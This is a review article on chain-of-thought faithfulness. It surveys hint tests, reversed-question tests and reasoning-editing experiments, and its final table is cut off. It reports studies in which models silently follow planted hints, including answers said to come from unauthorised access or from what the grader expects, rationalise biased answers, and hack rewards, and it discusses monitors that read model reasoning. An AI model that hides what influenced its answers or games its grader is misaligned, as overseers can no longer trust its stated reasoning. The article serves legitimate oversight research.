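# Chain-of-thought faithfulness: what single-agent studies measure, and what they leave open for groups of agents and for information-theoretic bounds

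## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes in ordinary language before it answers. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers care about faithfulness because many people already read chains of thought as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers based on chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medicine and autonomous systems.

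Their working example is a school geometry question about the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that it needs the third side, gets √(25 + 144) = 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, adds 5 + 12 + 13, and answers 30 cm. The steps are right and the answer follows from them, but the text doesn't show whether the model actually used those steps to reach 30.

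In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write this way by prompting alone. They put a few worked solutions (eight for most of their arithmetic tests) before the question, and large models imitated the format and solved more problems. They described the resulting text as a window into the model's behaviour, but said that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

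Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 use reinforcement learning to reward good final answers, and the models learn to reason at length before answering. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between this trained reasoning and prompted reasoning matters for trust. Training pushes prompted reasoning to look helpful and harmless, as it does any other output. In a reasoning model, the reward depends on the final answer, so this pressure affects the reasoning only indirectly, and the text may contain things that training has discouraged in the final output, such as an intent to misbehave. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that findings about prompted models hold for reasoning models.

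### Plausible reasoning and correct reasoning

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation can easily be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. For example, a developer might add a second component to a classifier and train it on explanations that humans wrote. Its output will sound like a human explanation but need not reflect how the classifier made its prediction. Conversely, a model that picks option B because B was right in every earlier example, and says so, gives a faithful explanation even though its reason is terrible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending next to a plausible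 but unfaithful explanation will take the explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the computation, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

Reasoning is correct if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Correct reasoning can still be unfaithful if the model writes it after settling on the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small models answering two-option questions. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on each model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. On three of the four tasks, the probe predicted the eventual answer with a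 score (AUC) mostly above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. On one sports question, a model that had stated a true premise and answered correctly now gave the opposite answer and supported it by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

If a model can change its premises to suit its answer, there is reason to doubt that the original premises led to the answer, even though they were true. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful, because the model may have used the same considerations internally. Models also don't always settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy recall questions from its activations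 long before the text revealed them, but on graduate-level science questions the answer emerged in the activations and the text together.

Incorrect reasoning can be faithful. Lanham and colleagues gave a model a problem about an invented people, 30% of whom own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. Asked what share of the population owns at least four, the model multiplied and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in one step of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. It reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The planted mistake led to the wrong answer, so to that extent the text explains it. But the text doesn't explain why the model chose 4.67% when 7.2% was also an option and is closer to 6%. This example shows why faithfulness comes in degrees.

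Barez and colleagues would not call the Huhulian reasoning faithful, because their definition requires the steps to be procedurally correct as well as to reflect the decision process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition from Camburu that separates these two requirements. That definition is better to work with because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, we should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. A right answer does not show that the stated reasoning is faithful, either. Barez and colleagues describe a model that computed a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then used the true value of 13 in the next step without comment, so its written steps did not show how it reached the right perimeter.

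### Grounded reasoning and monitorable reasoning

Grounding is the degree to which statements have support in the evidence supplied. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, show how it differs from faithfulness with a system that answers from retrieved documents. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers Berlin, citing a document that states as much. Perhaps it took the answer from the document. Perhaps it had the answer in its weights all along and attached the document afterwards. The output is identical and well grounded either way, but the citation is faithful only if the system used the document. A system can also misread a passage and then cite that passage as its source. That is a true account of where the claim came from, for a claim the passage does not support. (Wallat and colleagues' formal definition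 would exclude this case, since it requires support as well as causal influence.)

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily such citations change. Their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the citations for 52 of 371 claims moved in this way. The original citation to the Ledger article was correct, but it was poor evidence of where the answer came from if four pasted words could change it.

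The word "faithful" is ambiguous. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in work on text generation it traditionally means supported by the input. In *The Reasoning Trap*, a paper on models that debate one another, Shin (2026) scores "faithfulness" by splitting each response into claims and checking them against the evidence. This score measures grounding, so a group of models could score perfectly even if each member's reasoning misdescribed how that member reached its answer.

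Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. It depends on the reader as well as the text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model whose output is faithful but in French, read by a monitor that doesn't understand French. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut real case in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A panel of three language models judged another model's analyses of security flaws, with access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The panel matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Interventions on the analysing model's activations gave some evidence,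 of borderline statistical significance, that features tied to its stated reasoning influenced its verdicts.

Reasoning can be monitorable even if it leaves out much of how the model reached its output. Korbak and colleagues mention models that write things like "Let's hack" when they exploit a flaw in their reward. A monitor can catch the exploit from that phrase alone. Guan and colleagues conclude that establishing faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, which seems right when the purpose is to catch a known kind of misbehaviour. Monitorability is less helpful to a doctor who wants to know why a model proposed a particular diagnosis.

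### Two paths from prompt to answer

Write P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer. The prompt can influence the answer through the reasoning, or directly:

```
P ───► C ───► A
│             ▲
└─────────────┘
```

The direct path exists because the model still has the whole prompt as input, along with the reasoning, when it produces its answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) accordingly distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect the decision process, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the generated text. An explanation written after the answer therefore cannot be causally faithful. A chain of thought can be, since it comes before the answer, but the answer may still not depend on it.

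*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) holds that in faithful reasoning the information that matters travels along P → C → A, and breaks this into three properties.

- Sufficiency: the reasoning alone determines the answer, so that someone who saw only C could work out A.
- Completeness: for someone who already has C, P adds nothing more about A.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer. (Korbak and colleagues use the same word for something else, namely that a task is too hard for the model to do without writing.)

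A researcher can estimate sufficiency and completeness from a collection of transcripts, but to estimate necessity they have to run an experiment in which they alter C and observe the effect.

If a model settles on 30 cm straight from the prompt and then writes out the geometry, its reasoning is sufficient, because it ends in 30, and complete, because a reader who has it needs nothing further from the prompt. It is not necessary, because the model would still answer 30 without it. Now suppose the triangle question is multiple choice and the reasoning stops at "30 cm", so the model has to use the prompt to find that 30 cm is option D. This reasoning is necessary, because changing 30 to 32 would change the letter, but it is neither sufficient nor complete, because the letter also depends on the list of options. A low completeness score can therefore be harmless. Reasoning can also be complete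 without being sufficient. If a model is asked for a coin toss and writes that both sides are equally likely before it picks one, the reasoning doesn't determine the outcome, but the prompt adds no further information about it.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but perfect sufficiency implies completeness, because if the reasoning fixed the answer beyond any doubt, the prompt could not add anything. The implication fails only because sufficiency is a matter of degree in practice. Reasoning might point to the actual answer in 95 cases out of 100 while a hint in the prompt overrides it in the other five, and those five may be the ones an overseer cares about.

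Reasoning can have all three properties and still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues consider adding a false line to the triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its final step, never mention the line, and answer 32. The reasoning then determines the answer, and the prompt adds no further information about it. If the model reads its answer off the final step, the reasoning is also necessary. Yet a reader would not learn why the sum is wrong. Jia and colleagues treat the unmentioned hint as the standard example of incompleteness. This fits the case they illustrate, where the answer changes while the reasoning stays nearly the same, but not cases where the reasoning ends in the hinted answer. Those cases require checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

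### Why every measure is a proxy

Anyone with a model's weights can record every number it computes, but nobody can reliably translate those numbers into reasons, so there is nothing to check the written reasoning against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't serve as the check, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but reveal nothing about how the system works.

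So researchers test for a property that faithful explanations should have. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests available then measured self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when someone edits its input. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the outputs could agree even if separate internal processes produced the answer and the explanation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still describes all existing metrics as proxies, because there is no ground truth about the model's underlying reasoning.

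Access to a model's activations helps, but researchers still have to interpret what they find. Li and colleagues could recover the steps of a model's stated reasoning from its activations, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have detected the model processing its own text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after reasoning. The overlap was generally high, but it barely predicted whether removing the shared features would affect the answer. Researchers can also build a task in which they know the true cause of the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such ground truth is specific to the task and how it was constructed.

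Nearly all of this research studies a single model that writes both the reasoning and the answer, and tests whether the reasoning explains that answer. Some experimenters change the question, often by planting a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Others cut or corrupt the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or read and alter the model's activations. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores reasoning by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Theorists try to bound how much the reasoning can reveal. When several models work together, they also read one another's text, and an agent may keep some of its reasoning private while sending other text as messages. According to Shin, the single-agent literature lacks both an extension to such groups and an information-theoretic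 bound.

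## Experiments that change the question

A researcher can add a sentence to a prompt that gives the model a reason to choose a particular answer, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. If adding only that sentence changes the answer, the sentence is part of the true explanation, and reasoning that omits it is incomplete.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they placed worked examples before a multiple-choice question and reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the real question, and argued for it in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning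 problems. On a separate task about social bias, the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds. Both models are obsolete, but researchers still use the design.

### The hint test step by step

Most later versions state the hint more openly. The procedure goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
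3. Keep the cases where the model first chose something else and now chooses B. Drop the others.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the hint's influence. Another language model usually does the checking.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of the kept cases that pass step 4. If 100 answers switch to B and the reasoning credits the professor in 25 of them, the rate is 25%. Many papers call this number the faithfulness score, but that name implies more than the procedure measures.

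Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Averaged over the types of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were innocuous, like a professor's opinion. Others presented the answer as coming from a system the model had accessed without authorisation, and left the model to decide whether to use it. For those hints, the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1, so R1 did worse than Claude on the hints an overseer would most want to know about, despite its higher average.

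Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a preference for short explanations can't account for the omissions. Disclosure rates also tended to be lower on harder questions. Chen and colleagues suspected that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would disclose hints more often, so they trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The disclosure rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

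In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to take the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases cancer risk, where the hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint.

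These questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to reason in writing. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that a harder task might force models to write out their real reasoning. The results therefore don't show how often a model would leave an influence out of its written reasoning on a task it could only do step by step.

### Correcting for chance switches

Some answers change when any text is added to the prompt, whatever it says. A few of these changes will land on the hinted option by chance, so the reasoning has no influence from the hint to report. Counting these cases understates how often the model reports a hint that did influence its answer.

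Switches to the unhinted options show how large the problem is. Suppose each question has four options and the hint always points to one the model did not choose at first. With the hint, 20% of answers switch to the hinted option, and 8% switch to the other two options combined. The hint gave no reason to choose either of those two, so the 8% is noise, or 4% per option. If noise lands on the hinted option equally often, 4 of the 20 percentage points are noise, which is a fifth of the switches to that option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 20% of the switches to the hinted option, and only four fifths of those switches were real, the corrected rate is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25%.

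In general, let p be the share of answers that switch to the hint, q the share that switch to any other option, and n the number of options:

```
corrected rate = raw rate ÷ (1 − q / ((n − 2) × p))
```

Chen and colleagues' scores include a correction for chance switching. The arithmetic above assumes that noise spreads evenly over the options and that the reasoning never mentions the hint in a chance switch. The first assumption is reasonable on average if the researcher picks the hinted option at random, but it fails when the model's first answer was wrong. The right answer is then among the remaining options, and some models will move to it for good reasons, which inflates q. If either assumption fails in these ways, the corrected rate is too high.

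The correction also becomes unstable when hints have little effect. If only 10% of answers switch to the hint while 16% switch to another answer, the formula turns a raw rate of 20% into 100%. Avoiding the noise is better than correcting for it. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and every hint points to a wrong answer, so the model's original errors can't be mistaken for the hint's influence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out results from tests of this type if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

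### Differences between models and between hints

Two models are a small sample, but Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this spread. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

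The type of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

| Hint | What the prompt tells the model | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
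| Unethical information | This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

(A sixth hint reordered the options so that the target was always first. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.)

A model's average acknowledgement rate can hide large differences between hints. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 24.2% for the professor's opinion and 96.4% for the grader's expected letter. GPT-OSS-120B ranked second overall, at 84.9%, but its rate for the consistency hint was only 16.7%. The overall figure of 69.7% also gives more weight to hints that changed more answers. The unethical hint, which had the highest acknowledgement rate, changed 3,232 answers, so it counts about five times as much as the consistency hint, which had the lowest rate and changed only 650. An unweighted average of the five rates in the table is 63%.

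DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young lists more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for acknowledgement as likely reasons. Changing the judge alone moves Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Chance switching doesn't explain the difference, since Young's rates are uncorrected and a correction would raise them further. The wording of the hints seems the most promising explanation for the difference on stolen answers. Anthropic's prompt left the model to decide whether to use the answer, while Young's told the model to use it, which gave a model that followed the instruction an obvious reason to mention it.

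Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that uses only misleading hints could therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges hints that are useful but improper.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer shown to the user for keywords that signal an acknowledgement. The keywords appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression. Another possible explanation is that the prompt required the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer has little room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer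 will miss most of the acknowledgements.

### Newer models, and hints that arrive through tools

The hint test usually puts the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from searches, emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling. Their hints revealed a person's preferences. In a scenario about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, for example, the hint indicated whether the person leaned liberal or conservative. Each hint was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either after the user's question or as the result of a tool call.

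They also set a stricter standard than most studies. The reasoning has to state the decision to tailor the answer, so mentioning the person's politics and then arguing for the matching side is not enough. On all 15 models, the reasoning met this standard more often when the hint was in the user's message than when a tool returned it, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B. OLMo-3.1-32B had the third-highest rate in Young's study, but that high rate evidently did not carry over when the hint was delivered differently. The same concern applies to messages from other agents, which can also act as hints.

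A low rate of recording the decision does less harm if the model rarely follows the hint. Gema and colleagues therefore also report the share of all hinted cases in which the answer follows the hint and the reasoning doesn't record the decision. If a model follows the hint half the time and its reasoning omits the decision in 40% of those cases, this share is 20%. OLMo's reasoning rarely recorded the decision for tool results, but its answers seldom followed them, so its share was low. For every model, the share was still 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

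Instructions did not reliably fix this. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because they silently adopted hints in the user's message more often, so the narrower gap doesn't indicate an improvement. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points for any model.

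The 25% and 39% figures have no simple equivalent for the leading proprietary models of late 2026. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October and found that none had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's recent system cards include scores for unfaithful thinking, which show that it persists but is becoming less common in the more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports.

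OpenAI gives the most detail about hints, though its test differs. It uses a second model to judge, from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), whether a planted change influenced the answer. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall drop, which also covers tests without hints, came from very short or empty reasoning. But on a set of health questions labelled "Patient Opinion", the gap remained even when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale.

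On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. So the final answer can disclose an influence that the reasoning leaves out, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss that influence. The usual pattern in Young's data is the opposite.

### Asking the question in reverse

Hints are unusual in questions, and models may respond to them differently than to the influences they normally encounter. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked a model whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. One answer should be yes and the other no. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

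When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and wrongly answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

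The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about matters like locations and film release dates, with ten responses to each question. Three conditions had to hold before a pair counted as unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. If it always gets one right and gets the other right half the time, 15 of its 20 answers are the same word.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
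- The question with lower accuracy was the one where this lean favoured the wrong answer.

A model that simply doesn't know the facts and guesses would usually fail the first condition, because its accuracy would be poor on both questions. Among the models tested, the rates included these:

| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
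| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be compared directly with the 75% of hints that its reasoning failed to mention, because the two figures have different denominators. The hint test counts only answers that the hint changed, while the reversed-question test counts every pair, including those where the model knew the facts and nothing biased its answer. The 0.04% shows that this kind of contradiction is rare in that model, but not how often the model's reasoning would disclose a bias when one is at work.

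More thinking didn't always improve faithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information when given the smaller budget, but made up reasons for a yes or a no when given the larger one.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the contradictions as rationalisation, in which the model is biased towards an answer and then finds reasons for it. They also consider that changing the order of the words may change which facts the model recalls, and that its answer may follow from those facts. If the model recalls one release date for a film in the first conversation and another in the second, each chain of thought could be a true account of how it reached its answer. But they point out that the errors match the model's general bias towards yes or no, and that this bias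 is partly detectable in its activations before the reasoning starts. This makes rationalisation more likely overall, but it can't show which explanation is right for any single pair. Some pairs were also flagged by chance. When they collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

A different kind of mismatch appeared on hard maths problems. Some models reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step without flagging it, yet classified the same step as illogical when asked about it separately.

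### Reasoning that omits more than the hint

The hint test discards every case in which the answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happens in 67% to 76% of cases. The test also ignores everything in the reasoning except the hint, so a model could mention the hint every time and still leave out half of what it needed to solve the problem.

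To cover the rest, Meek and colleagues added a measure of verbosity, meaning whether the text lists every factor the task needs. Several strong models each list the factors needed to solve a question, and Claude 4 Sonnet merges their lists. A smaller model then checks which of these factors appear in the reasoning that the tested model wrote without a hint. The monitorability score combines verbosity with acknowledgement of the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking 68.8%, and QwQ-32B 67.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 42.2%.

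Verbosity is useful to a monitor, who can only check steps that are written down, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The list of factors reflects other models' assessments of how the problem should be solved, and the tested model may have solved it differently. Reasoning written to justify an answer already chosen could also mention every factor.

Meek and colleagues' treatment of unchanged answers raises a similar problem. They count it against a model if its reasoning omits the hint even when the answer stays the same, and they call these cases hidden unfaithfulness. But if the hint had no effect, leaving it out is accurate. The model may instead have considered the hint and rejected it, and the experiment can't distinguish these two cases. These omissions are therefore better treated as information the monitor lacks than as misreporting.

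### Whether silence is unfaithful

Suppose the prompt says the professor prefers B. The model writes an argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B. The hint has affected the answer through the written reasoning, but the hint test counts the reasoning as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to this. They argue that a model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any short account in words must leave things out. An account that omits a factor is incomplete, which is different from misdescribing how the model reached its answer.

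The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to the cases where the reasoning omitted the hint. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, which should not happen if the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that omitted the hint and that they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. Finally, they used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, and found that part of the hint's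 effect on the answer passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

This is good evidence that silent reasoning often affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it explains the answer. A reader of the argument for B learns how the model reached B, but not that the model might have argued just as well for D if the professor had preferred D. The earlier triangle example, with the false line in the prompt, has the same structure.

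They also suggest that if the reasoning omits the hint only because it is compressed, repeated sampling should sometimes produce reasoning that includes it. They measured the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made almost no difference.

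A model could reach the 90% score even if it rarely mentioned the hint in any single answer. If each attempt independently mentions the hint 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, yet 87% of the answers people read would omit the hint. A rising curve also can't distinguish compression from concealment, because a model that concealed the hint most of the time would produce the same curve. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, the flat curves for metadata and visual markers suggest real unfaithfulness.

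The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want further verification before anyone treats a chain of thought as an explanation, but they would keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. In their reply to that position paper, Zaman and Srivastava say explicitly that they don't claim all chains of thought are faithful. They reject the inference that a chain of thought must be made up because it fails to mention something.

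The hint test is still useful without that inference. Once chance switches are accounted for, a silent switch means that the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it. That is a failure for an overseer, whether the cause was compression or concealment. Gema and colleagues had a monitor read transcripts to detect answers tailored to a preference. It did worse in the conditions where silent adoption was more common, with a correlation of −0.54 across 32 combinations of model and condition. This doesn't establish that the omissions made monitoring harder, since stronger or subtler hints could affect both.

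Mentioning a planted hint is weaker evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful than omitting it is that the reasoning is unfaithful. A model can bring up the hint while checking an answer it reached by other means, so the mention doesn't prove that the rest of its account is true. Such tests also cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a broader test that doesn't require planting a hint or checking whether the model mentions it. One model answers a question and explains its answer, and other models then predict its answers to altered versions of the question, with and without the explanation. The gain in accuracy measures how informative the explanation is. However, an explanation could also raise accuracy just by revealing what the model knows about the subject.

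Experiments that change the question can't detect some failures. Davies and Bearman note that hints are suited to catching justifications written after the fact. Hints don't show whether a model uses the act of writing to support computation that the words don't describe, or whether it hides information in its choice of words. To look for those failures, researchers have to keep the question the same and alter the reasoning.

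## Experiments that edit the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning in four ways, each to test a hypothesis about how the text might fail to explain the answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

- **Cutting the reasoning short.** They asked for the answer after no sentences, after one, after two, and so on. This tests for post-hoc reasoning, written after the model has settled on its answer. If the answer stops changing early, the later sentences didn't produce it.
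- **Inserting a mistake.** Another model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the tested model continued from there, as in the earlier example about televisions. This also tests for post-hoc reasoning, since a model that uses its text should often be led astray.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded the first part of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the tested model finished it. This tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. If it does, rewording should lower accuracy.
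- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. A model does some computation for every token in its input, so longer text might help whatever it says. If that explains the benefit of reasoning, dots should help too.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all tasks. Dots did not improve accuracy, and on two tasks it fell slightly. Neither a code in the wording nor the extra computation seems to explain why reasoning helped this model. The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than the dots result, because a paraphrase keeps the choice and order of facts, so a code that relied on those would survive.

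### Scoring early answers

To score the early-answering test, a researcher plots how often the shortened reasoning leads to the same answer as the full reasoning. Suppose the results are:

```
share of the text kept:    0%    25%    50%    75%    100%
same answer as full text:  60%   70%    80%    95%    100%
```

Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips, each a quarter wide, with average heights of 0.65, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.975. The area under the line is 0.25 × 3.25 = 0.8125, so the area over it is about 0.19. A score of zero would mean the text never changed the answer.

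Lanham and colleagues calculate this area separately for chains of each length, then average the results, weighting each length by its share of the chains. If three quarters of the chains have four sentences and score 0.19, and the rest have six sentences and score 0.31, the task scores 0.22. Lanham and colleagues don't state how they calculate each area, and the method affects the score. In the example above, averaging the disagreement over the four shortened versions gives 0.24 instead of 0.19.

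Their scores varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
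| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

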